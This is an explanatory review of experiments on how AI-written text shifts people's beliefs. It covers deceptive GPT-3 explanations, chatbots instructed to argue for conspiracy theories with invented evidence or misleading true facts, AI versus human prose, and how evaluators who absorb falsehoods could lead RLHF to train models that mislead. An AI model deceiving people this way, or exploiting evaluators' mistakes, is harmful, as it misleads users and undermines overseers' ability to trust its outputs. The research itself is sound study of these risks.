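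The invented events used by Ecker and colleagues largely avoid this problem, and both kinds of intervention worked better with them. Average reliance was 6.87 out of 10 among people who read only the false claim and 4.11 among those who never read it.

| After the false claim, people read | Reliance | Share of the claim's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the source | 5.17 | 62% |
| A correction | 4.62 | 82% |
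| Both | 4.17 | 98% |

In the attack on the source, readers learned, for example, that the researcher who recommended Cendexyl had not disclosed funding from its manufacturer. This was a reason to doubt that particular claim, whereas Spearing's warning was a reason to doubt AI. The attack also came after the claim and included an instruction to disregard it, so it was partly a correction. But specificity can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues accused a fictional magazine of repeatedly making false claims, and this still removed more than half of the effect, though it was about as general as the warning about AI. People may find it easier to give up a claim about an unfamiliar drug than an argument about taxes.

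Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment offers better evidence that specific information helps, even on political questions and when people receive it before the persuasion starts. They showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. This group's opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half the shift with the label alone, and its members reported arguing against the chatbot more in their own minds.

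### When people know that the content is false

Misleading content may keep much of its influence even when people receive a specific warning about it and believe the warning. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 75 people read that the bribery video was a deepfake before they watched it. Afterwards, 52 of them said they thought it was fake, but 54% of those 52 still judged the official guilty based on the video. In a control group that watched a version with the confession obscured, 12% judged him guilty based on what they saw.

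The task may partly explain this, because the official was a character in a story and participants had little besides the video to judge him by. They may have taken the confession as part of the plot, but people wouldn't treat a fake confession by a real politician that way. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants saw a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Warning them that the video had been flagged as a deepfake reduced its effect on their judgements of guilt but did not remove it. Introducing the witness as a convicted fraudster instead of a respected doctor also reduced the effect. But the warning helped less when people already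 distrusted the witness, and about half of the effect remained with both measures in place. Combining a warning with an attack on the source's credibility therefore does not reliably cancel the effect of false information, although the economics experiment might suggest that it does.

People learn to discount an AI system when they can see its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser. For some of them, the adviser argued for the wrong answer every time. It persuaded them 21% of the time when the researchers showed them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, which readers of an economics article rarely get, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and they relied on it no less than on an adviser that had always been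 right.

Spearing's participants rated the statements on taxes about a minute after reading, when the byline, the warning and the correction were fresh in their minds. If people forget who wrote an article, or that it was corrected, sooner than they forget its argument, the combined intervention would protect them less a week later than it did in the experiment.

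## AI systems that argue for false claims

The tax articles in Spearing's experiments mixed false claims with arguments for them, so the results can't show how much the arguments added. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. An AI system told some participants only that a statement was true or false, and gave others a reason as well. The statements were about the world, so people could use what they already knew to reject a wrong answer.

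### A verdict with and without a reason

The researchers showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each. People rated every headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. For 289 of them, the feedback was only a verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". The other 300 also read a reason for the verdict. In both groups, about half of the verdicts were wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also describes 610 people who did the same task with trivia statements.

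GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, wrote the reasons by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The researchers kept the better ones and checked them for accuracy. One of the false trivia statements was that the black box in a plane is black. GPT-3 supported it by explaining that the box has a coat of corrosion-proof aluminium paint known as matte black. (The boxes are bright orange.)

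The table shows the average ratings after feedback, calculated from the published regression.

| Statements | Correct verdict | Correct verdict with reason | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

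Most of the change in belief came from the wrong verdict alone. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another quarter of a point and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. The wrong verdict lowered ratings of true headlines by about 1.0 point compared with the correct verdict, or 1.4 when both came with reasons. Danry and colleagues report larger falls for true headlines, of 1.72 points from the wrong verdict and a further 0.72 from the reason, but these are interaction terms, which measure how far the effect on true headlines differed from the effect on false ones.

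Even with a reason, the average rating of false headlines stayed below the midpoint of 3, so people became less sure the headlines were false but, on average, did not come to believe them. The average rating of true headlines did cross the midpoint. Some of the true headlines sounded made up, such as one about rats attacking staff at a New York restaurant and eating its avocados, which may have made them easy to discredit.

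On trivia, a bare verdict was enough to take the average past the midpoint, and a reason made no detectable difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about matters in which they have no personal stake. Differences in what people believed beforehand could also explain why the verdict alone did so much. Let p be the chance someone gives a statement of being true before the feedback, and r the chance they think the AI's verdict is right. If the AI calls the statement true, they should now give it a chance of:

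pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and it says a statement is true, their confidence in the statement should rise from 30% to 63% for obscure trivia, but only from 10% to 31% for a headline they already find absurd. Accepting the AI's verdict on the trivia is reasonable when the AI seems reliable, and the participants had no way of knowing that it was wrong half the time.

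### Deceptive and honest reasons compared

The claim in both titles, that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, is based on how far ratings moved. Ratings of false headlines moved by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. Ratings of true headlines moved by 0.94 and 0.54 points, respectively.

However, an honest explanation often matches what people already believe, which limits how far it can change their ratings. The published average rating for false headlines was 1.61 after honest explanations, with an average change of 0.39, so the starting average was at most 2.00. After deceptive explanations it was 2.64, with an average change of 0.68, so the starting average was at least 1.96. If the headlines in both conditions started out equally believable, the starting average was therefore about 2. An honest explanation could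 lower a rating of 2 by at most one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to three.

Honest explanations therefore moved people about 40% of the way to the end of the scale on false headlines, and deceptive ones moved them less than a quarter of the way. On true headlines, by the same method, the figures were about 30% for honest explanations and 40% for deceptive ones. Neither kind consistently moved people further. The title of the group's first abstract on the experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing* (2022), describes this result more accurately than the later titles do.

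### Faulty logic, knowledge and reflection

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. In one example, a false headline said that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation supported this by describing a bus tour for a different campaign. Danry and colleagues report that invalid explanations were less effective for false headlines, by 0.35 points (p = 0.02), and conclude that teaching people logic could protect them.

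That conclusion rests on only 11 false headlines, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. The two sets could differ in many ways besides logic. One "valid" explanation merely repeated the headline's claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook. One invalid explanation answered a story about Michelle Obama filing for divorce with a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign, which anyone could see is irrelevant without training in logic. The published analysis also seems to include everyone who saw only verdicts without explanations, although the text describes it as limited to people who read explanations.

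People who said they knew more about a topic got little protection from it. Danry and colleagues suggest that such people may even be more susceptible to deceptive explanations because of overconfidence, but their regression doesn't support this. With all the relevant terms added up, people who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher believed the false headlines 0.16 points less after a wrong verdict with no explanation, and 0.05 points less after a wrong verdict with one. The explanation removed most of a small advantage but didn't create a disadvantage. People also rated their knowledge after reading the feedback, and a confident explanation may make someone feel well informed. Fazio's team avoided this problem by testing people's knowledge two weeks before they read the errors.

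Reflective thinking made no detectable difference either. The researchers measured it with three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, a coarse test that could have missed a modest benefit. People who trusted AI more did follow its wrong verdicts more, whether or not it gave reasons.

### Conversations for and against a conspiracy theory

A one-sentence reason from GPT-3 is a weak argument by current standards. Research on conspiracy theories provides much better evidence of what a capable model can do in conversation, and it began with an attempt to correct them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. MIT Sloan reported that the three researchers warned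 that the same technology could be used to spread such theories.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue, so that everyone's belief could rise or fall. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

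The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training, and the second used the standard version. In both, the chatbot moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it. The fourth experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards. Three of them mostly did as instructed:

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
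|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

These are large shifts for conversations that typically lasted less than ten minutes. The models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, and the participants about 120. Nobody can check that much material while reading, and Costello's team argues that people respond to anything that looks like a relevant fact. In the table, the model that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

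The evidence that the chatbots changed people's beliefs is strong, because people randomly assigned to a chatbot arguing for or against a conspiracy theory ended up about 40 points apart. The evidence that arguing for a theory works as well as arguing against it is weaker, because there was no control group that talked about something else or simply rated the theory twice. If merely thinking about a theory for ten minutes raised belief in it by three points, whatever the chatbot argued, then arguing for and against would both have had an effect of about 20 points with Claude. In the other experiments, effects that appeared equal could mean that arguing against the theory actually had an effect six points larger.

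Some people changed their views much more than others. In an analysis of all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference. The researchers had screened out people with firm views, so the results may not apply to them.

### Correction and lasting effects

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, confirmed that they understood this, and then talked with a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, people typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

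After the second conversation, belief ended below its starting point, which looks much better than the result of Spearing's correction. But the second conversation, like that correction, argued against the theory, so the first could still have had a lasting effect. Suppose someone's rating starts at 50, rises to 70, and falls to 45 after the correction. If a similar person who started at 50 and heard only the case against the theory ended at 30, the false claims would still be adding 15 points to the first person's rating. To rule this out, researchers need to compare corrected people with people who heard the correction without first being misled, as well as with their own earlier ratings.

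Everyone received a correction for ethical reasons, which also means that nobody knows how long the false belief would otherwise have lasted. Only the effect of debunking has been followed up for two months. The shift towards a conspiracy theory might last as long, or it might fade once people read something else about the topic. Outside an experiment, few people would get a personal rebuttal minutes after being misled.

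### Misleading people with accurate statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments, even when arguing for a conspiracy theory. Debunking worked as well as before. Arguing for the theory still raised belief, but by much less than before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory using mostly accurate claims, and raised belief 64% as much as the standard model did without the instruction. The researchers attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model didn't support the theory. However, a rough calculation suggests that the two effects contributed about equally, assuming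 the standard model almost always complied and raised belief by 10 to 20 points.

The remaining effect shows that a model can mislead people without stating falsehoods. It can pick the suspicious facts about an event, leave out the ordinary explanations, and put two true statements side by side so that they seem connected, which the researchers call paltering. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory also rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Checking each statement separately would not reveal the problem, just as it would not reveal that an AI summary had left out a collision.

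### Believing a claim and remembering its source

A person may leave one of these conversations thinking that the US government probably staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 without having a false memory of anything. They may remember exactly which chatbot told them so and what reasons it gave, and still believe it. To change their mind, they would have to find a fault in those reasons or learn that the chatbot was unreliable.

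The reasons seem to matter more than the source. According to the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, research has found that debunking conversations work mainly through the facts the model presents, and that they also work when people think they are talking to a human expert.

Neither study quite measured adoption, here meaning that a person later reports the false claim as true because of the AI's argument. Participants in both gave their ratings within minutes of the argument, and an average can rise without anyone crossing from disbelief to belief. A person who moves from 40 to 60 on the conspiracy scale has arguably adopted the claim, but one who moves from 55 to 75 already leaned towards it. Some of the participants' theories may also be true, such as the idea that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute.

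The fourth conspiracy experiment asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When a model was told to argue for the theory, the share rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People who had become more inclined to believe a theory were evidently reluctant to assert it in public. They may have worried about their reputation, or they may not have been convinced enough to repeat the claim. Either way, the belief ratings overstate how many people would report the falsehood as true.

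In another respect, both studies may understate how much people came to believe, because they asked only about each argument's conclusion. An argument for a false conclusion usually contains other false claims. For example, to discredit a true statement about the Empire State Building, GPT-3 wrote that the building has only 44 lifts. Someone could reject the conclusion and still remember the number, much as readers of fiction pick up errors from stories they know to be invented. Similarly, a person who gives up the conspiracy theory after a correction could still believe some of the invented evidence for it. Testing people on the supporting claims a week later, and asking where they had learned them, would show whether an argument makes people remember false claims as well as change their opinions.

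### What the models argue for

Three of the four newer models argued for conspiracy theories in at least 88% of the conversations where they were told to. According to the abstract, people found the chatbot more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory, and trusted AI more afterwards, although one passage in the results reports the opposite.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model, is the best evidence that this is avoidable. It followed the instruction to promote the theory only 21.4% of the time and usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false. Costello is also optimistic because of the debunking results, and Carnegie Mellon University quotes him on people's willingness to change their minds "when shown good arguments". In the later experiments, however, people also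 changed their minds when shown bad arguments.

The harm depends on how often models argue for false claims in ordinary use, without being told to. Two tests from August 2026 gave different results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after the charity had published corrections. The two tests used different claims, and chatbots may do better on propaganda that fact-checkers have written about for years than on a new fake image.

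## Whether AI prose is easier to absorb than human prose

The conspiracy experiments show that a language model's arguments can change people's beliefs, but the same arguments written by a person might have changed them just as much. Most of the memory experiments don't answer this question either, and those that varied the byline did so on text that ChatGPT had drafted. To test whether AI prose makes false statements easier to absorb, researchers have to compare it with human prose.

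### What a fair comparison requires

To test whether AI prose is easier to absorb than human prose, researchers need texts from both that make the same claims. If an AI invents its own falsehoods while the human ones come from social media, people may accept more from one set because its claims are more plausible. Readers also need to have the same beliefs about who wrote each text, so researchers should either name no author or label half of each writer's texts as AI-written and half as human-written. The texts should have the same length and format, since Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's participants found false claims more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article.

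If researchers ask a model to write simply or convincingly, they have to ask the human writers for the same, or they will measure the effect of the request. They also need many texts. An experiment with 2,000 readers, one text by a model and one by a person can measure the difference between those two texts very precisely, but another person might have written a clearer one. Finally, researchers need to test readers some time after they read, because readers may find a statement credible without adopting it.

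Researchers sometimes have good reasons to break these rules. For example, to estimate the harm from AI propaganda, they should let the model generate its own claims, because propagandists might do so. But the result then combines the effects of the claims and the prose.

### Tweets by GPT-3 and by Twitter users

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, compared tweets on 11 topics that attract misinformation, such as vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. They collected real tweets and had GPT-3 write others. For each topic, they used five true and five false tweets from each source, 220 in all. In late 2022, they showed 697 people one tweet per topic and asked whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

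| Tweets | Judged accurate when a Twitter user wrote them | Judged accurate when GPT-3 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| True | 72% | 84% |
| False | 8% | 11% |

People believed GPT-3's false tweets slightly more often than false tweets written by humans (p = 0.003). They also believed its true tweets more often, and that gap was four times as large in percentage points. Percentages near zero have little room to differ, so odds are a fairer comparison. The odds that people accepted a true tweet were about twice as high when GPT-3 had written it, and the odds for a false tweet were about 40% higher. Overall, people judged 87% of GPT-3's tweets correctly, compared with 82% of the human ones. Someone who saw equal numbers of true and false tweets would have been better informed by GPT-3's, but this benefit doesn't apply if a propagandist uses the model only to write false ones.

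Beliefs about authorship can't explain the difference, because people thought a human had written 63% of the real tweets and 63% of GPT-3's.

However, the tweets matched only in topic. Spitale and colleagues told GPT-3, for example, to explain why climate change is real, while the Twitter users wrote for their own reasons. A true tweet that jokes or complains about the climate is harder to classify than one that explains it. People took 29 seconds on average to judge a true tweet by a Twitter user and 21 seconds for one by GPT-3, although the tweets were about equally long. A public health agency might write explanations just as clear as GPT-3's, and the researchers suggest comparing the two.

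The small difference between GPT-3's false tweets and those from Twitter users could also be due to the particular tweets used. The main analysis allowed for differences between people, but each source supplied only 55 false tweets. For example, the share of people who believe a false tweet might vary between tweets with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In that case, two random sets of 55 tweets would differ by at least three points about one time in nine, even if GPT-3 and Twitter users were equally convincing on average. Using more tweets would reduce this risk, but recruiting more people would not.

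### Different falsehoods, different results

A later experiment with GPT-4 had the opposite result. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, without telling them that the statements were false or who had written them. GPT-4 wrote ten, and the other ten were human-written statements from fact-checking websites and an earlier study. People rated the human statements as accurate 49.6% of the time and GPT-4's 36.3%. They were about equally willing to share both kinds.

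Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the type of content explains the conflict with Spitale's results. Grammatical errors may give away false tweets written by people, but news usually doesn't contain such errors. A simpler explanation is that the claims were different. Bashardoust's team had asked GPT-4 only for an incorrect statement about COVID-19, and one of its answers was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or low humidity. Most of the human falsehoods had presumably spread widely enough for fact-checkers to notice, and people's least believable inventions rarely spread that far. GPT-4's claims were newly made up and hadn't gone through this selection.

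Ten claims from each source is also very few. If the share of people who believe a claim varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of two random sets of ten will differ by 13 points or more about one time in 20.

Older comparisons are mixed as well. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) cites one in which people found AI-written news at least as credible as human-written news. In another, a model wrote articles for a given headline, and people trusted them more than human-written disinformation. If the human and AI articles shared a headline, they would make the same main claim, but the model could still make up everything else.

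*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) came closer to holding the claims constant. The researchers had ChatGPT reword false news items from a collection based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Ten people then judged whether various items were factual.

| Version | Share recognised as false |
|---|---|
| Original by a person | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT's paraphrase | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT's rewrite, meant to be more convincing | 24.2% |

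Paraphrasing made little difference. People recognised 2.3 points fewer of the paraphrases than of the originals (95% interval: 6.4 points fewer to 1.8 more), and four of the ten people did better on the paraphrases. For the convincing rewrites, the researchers had told ChatGPT to use a serious, calm and informative style. These were much harder to recognise, and nine of the ten people did worse on them.

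This is some evidence that AI wording does not make a false claim more believable unless someone asks for persuasive wording. But the researchers did not give a human writer the same request, and a competent editor might have improved the originals just as much. The experiment also used only ten raters, and it drew originals and rewrites from the same collection without matching them item by item. All the items were false, so it could not test whether a calm style would make true items more credible too, as GPT-3's style seems to have done for tweets.

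### Remembering history from GPT-4o's summaries

In all these experiments, people judged statements while looking at them. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) instead tested what people remembered, though only for true facts, in *Generating the Past*. In their first study, 193 Americans read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919. One group read a blog post by experts at the University of Washington, and the other read a summary by GPT-4o. The group that read GPT-4o's summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on questions about the strike (p = 0.001).

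The second study had about 1,900 participants, who resembled the US population in age, education, income and several other characteristics. They read about the strike and about the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups whose protests in the late 1960s led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The human texts were Wikipedia articles that the researchers lightly edited to match the length of GPT-4o's summaries. The difference was again 0.48 standard deviations (p < 0.001).

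With an effect of this size, a typical reader of the AI summary did better than roughly 68% of the people who read the human text. The 95% interval, estimated from the sample sizes, is about 0.2 to 0.8 in the first study and about 0.35 to 0.6 in the second.

In the second study, half of the participants were told whether a human or an AI had written the texts. This made no detectable difference to what they learned from the AI summaries, as with the labels on misleading summaries and articles. Participants who read GPT-4o's descriptions of the events from a conservative or liberal point of view also remembered more than those who read Wikipedia.

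### Whether the questions favoured GPT-4o

In the first study, GPT-4o had an advantage over the human experts because its prompt included the five facts that readers would be tested on. The researchers first had ChatGPT write five questions that the blog post answered. In a separate session, they gave it those questions with their answers and asked for a summary that would allow readers to answer them. They did this to make sure that both texts contained the tested facts and to keep the model from inventing facts. The experts had written about the strike without knowing that there would be a quiz.

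Karell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a best case for AI. They checked that GPT-4o had not put all the answers at the beginning, but it could have made them prominent in other ways, such as by giving each one its own sentence or leaving out competing details.

In the second study, the researchers obtained the summaries before the questions, so GPT-4o could not have written its summaries to fit the test. They then showed ChatGPT all the texts about an event, asked for questions that every text answered, checked these and chose three per event. The effect was just as large, so knowing the questions in advance is not a good explanation for the overall result.

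The questions may still have favoured GPT-4o in subtler ways. GPT-4o wrote three of the four texts about each event, so any fact that appeared in all four was one it had included every time. That fact may have been a minor point in the Wikipedia article. ChatGPT also wrote the questions, so their wording may have been closer to GPT-4o's texts than to Wikipedia's.

Wikipedia's articles may also contain more facts than GPT-4o's summaries in the same number of words. Suppose an article contains 50 facts, GPT-4o's summary contains 30, and readers of either text remember 15, with each fact equally likely to be remembered. GPT-4o's readers would then answer 50% of questions about shared facts correctly and Wikipedia's readers only 30%, although both groups had learned the same amount. Researchers could check this by asking about facts that appear in only one of the texts, or by having people write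 down everything they remember.

If AI prose is easier to absorb because it contains fewer facts, that would still matter for misinformation. A false detail might be easier to remember from a text with 30 facts than from one with 50. But a human writer could produce the same effect by leaving out just as much.

The experiments also included only three human texts, one blog post and two Wikipedia articles. The AI summaries in the second study were separate texts and all did well, so one unusually good summary is unlikely to explain the result. An unusually hard Wikipedia article is a more plausible explanation, because every AI summary of an event was compared with the same article. GPT-4o's sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's, and its summaries scored as more readable on two standard formulas.

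### Simplifying the same text

If GPT-4o's readers remembered more because its summaries were plainer, simplifying a text should help even when its content stays the same. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a test of this with 4,563 people. A system based on Google's Gemini simplified existing texts on six subjects while losing as little information as possible. People then answered multiple-choice questions about either the original or the simplified version.

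People who saw the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals, an improvement of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The result also held when people could no longer see the text while answering, so simplification did more than help them find the answers on the page. People also rated the simplified texts as easier to read.

This is better evidence about wording than Karell's, because the two versions had nearly the same content. It suggests that an AI can make text easier to learn from, though the benefit is modest when the AI cannot choose what to include. It does not show that AI does this better than people, since no human editor simplified the same texts.

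Professional plain-language writers may produce text that is about as easy to absorb as AI text. *ReLay* (2026), a paper on medical summaries for the public, cites research in which AI summaries were at least as readable and informative as human ones, and occasionally better. Medical writers spent more than 165 minutes on average on each summary, and using a language model cut drafting time by over 40%. The practical difference may therefore be time. A model can produce clear text about anything within seconds, including text that contains an error, while most human text is never edited as carefully as those medical summaries.

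### Summaries and web searches

Other comparisons have found that AI text has smaller benefits or even disadvantages. *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension*, an undergraduate honours project at the University of California, Riverside, assigned students in a business course to an AI-written summary, an AI audio summary or a human-written summary. The groups' scores on a quiz immediately afterwards did not differ significantly.

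This is weak evidence against Karell's result, because detecting an effect of 0.48 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 70 people per group, or 210 for three groups, and many courses have fewer students than that. The students also took a second quiz about four hours later, and their scores changed more favourably with the AI-written summary than with the human one. However, some of the later questions were easier. That alone would have helped every group, but the easier questions may also have covered points the AI summary explained better.

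The larger challenge comes from seven experiments with 10,462 participants, which Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) report in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad (2025) reports in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that ChatGPT users felt they had learned less than Google users did, and that their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. Other people, who did not know which tool the writers had used, found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

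Because ChatGPT might have given people less information than Google did, researchers in the second experiment gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in ChatGPT's style (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). In the third, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary results and others saw its AI Overview, the summary Google puts above them. Summaries led to shallower learning in both experiments. In another experiment, with about 800 people, ChatGPT linked to its sources, but only about a quarter of participants clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

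These findings are compatible with Karell's because the two teams compared different things. Both of Karell's groups read one finished text of about the same length, and a Wikipedia article is as much a summary as a ChatGPT answer. Melumad and Yun compared reading a summary with working out an answer from several pages. Yun told New Mexico State University, where he works, that searching makes people compare and combine sources, while a language model does this for them. A summary by a human editor would also do this for them, and might have led to equally thin advice.

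The teams also measured learning differently. Karell's participants answered multiple-choice questions about a few facts, while Melumad and Yun relied on how much people felt they had learned and on the advice they wrote. Someone who reads a short summary about gardening may remember how deep to plant tomato seeds, and so do better on a quiz about planting depth, but have little else to tell a friend. Someone who spends longer reading several websites may forget the depth but write better advice, because they remember a warning about slugs and a way to improve poor soil.

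Psychologists have an older explanation for why the second person might also remember more in the long run. According to *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, memories last longer when people think about what information means and connect it with what they already know. AI can supply those connections, so the reader doesn't have to make them. On this view, GPT-4o's advantage on an immediate quiz could shrink or reverse after a week. There was no sign of this in Riverside's later quiz, but the delay was only four hours and the quizzes were not equally difficult.

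*More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites an experiment in which undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT reported being more engaged than students who used traditional methods, but did worse on an ordinary test. The result reflects how the students worked as well as what they read.

For false statements, whether people read a summary or search for themselves could matter more than whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Someone who opens four pages about tomatoes may notice that one disagrees with the rest, while a summary gives only one version. If few people click on the summary's links, few will discover a mistake. But searching is not a dependable safeguard. Karell and colleagues cite research in which searching online to evaluate misinformation could make people find it more believable.

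### From true facts to false ones

If people remember more true facts from AI text, they may remember more false ones too, because readers process a false statement the same way as a true one unless they notice that it is false. Few of Karell's participants would have known the details of the Seattle strike, so if GPT-4o had given the wrong year as clearly as it gave the right one, they would probably have learned it just as well.

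The prediction is less certain for familiar facts. Readers have to understand a sentence before they can notice that it contradicts something they know, so clearer prose could make some errors easier to catch. The tweet results fit this idea, since GPT-3's writing raised acceptance of true claims much more than of false ones. But knowledge neglect, in which readers miss errors despite knowing the correct fact, gives reason to doubt it, as does Marsh and Fazio's finding that easier stories did not help readers reject errors.

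A direct test would put the same false general facts into AI-written and human-written texts and later test people's general knowledge. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Fazio and colleagues' method would need only a few changes. Several people and several models would receive the same list of facts, some of them false, and the same instructions about length and style. They would also write a second version of each text that left out the false facts. Participants would take a knowledge test two weeks before reading and another a week afterwards, without learning who had written anything. The effect of AI authorship would be:

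(AI text with false facts − AI text without them) − (human text with false facts − human text without them)

Each term is the share of questions that people answer with the false fact, so the result is how much more AI texts raise that share above control than human texts do. If human texts raised it by 20 points and AI texts by 25, the effect of AI authorship would be five points. Suppose that each participant sees only some of the false facts, so that researchers can calculate a rise for each person, and that these rises have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting the five-point difference four times out of five would then take about 390 readers for each kind of author, or about 780 in total. That is less than half the size of Karell's second study, though variation between the texts would increase the number needed.

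The experiment should also include human texts that a professional editor has made as plain as the AI ones. If people adopted as many errors from those texts as from the AI's, the cause would be plain writing, and warning readers about AI in particular would not address that cause.

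## What this means for people who evaluate AI output

AI developers pay people to judge their models' answers and use the judgements to train the models. These evaluators read a lot of AI text, some of it false. If they come to believe false statements as other readers do, they may later approve answers that repeat them, and developers will train the next version of the model on those approvals.

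### From a rating to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Evaluators score a model's answers, or choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer needed for training. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

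When evaluators choose between pairs, a common kind of reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that:

chance that an evaluator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If evaluators prefer a true answer to a false one 80% of the time, the true answer should score about 1.4 higher, and training pushes the model towards it. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.4. If most of them prefer the false answer, it should score higher, and training pushes the model towards it instead.

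*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, how an evaluator with limited time rates it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's score, although evaluators' ratings may rise with it. If evaluators tend to make a certain mistake, the reward model learns to predict it, and no later step checks the score against the truth. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as passing a software test. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists, as with a long report on a historical event.

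### How an adopted falsehood could reach the model

An evaluator who misses an error and comes to believe it may make further wrong judgements because of it. Suppose an evaluator is reviewing a long report on the Seattle General Strike and does not notice that the second page gives the wrong year. When the ninth page repeats the year, the evaluator misses the error again because it matches what they now believe. The next day, they compare two new answers about the strike and mark down the one with the right year.

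A simple example shows how much this could matter. The numbers are only illustrative. Of 1,000 answers, 200 contain a false claim, and evaluators approve all 800 correct ones. If c is the share of false answers that they catch, then:

share of approved answers that are false = 200(1 − c) / [800 + 200(1 − c)]

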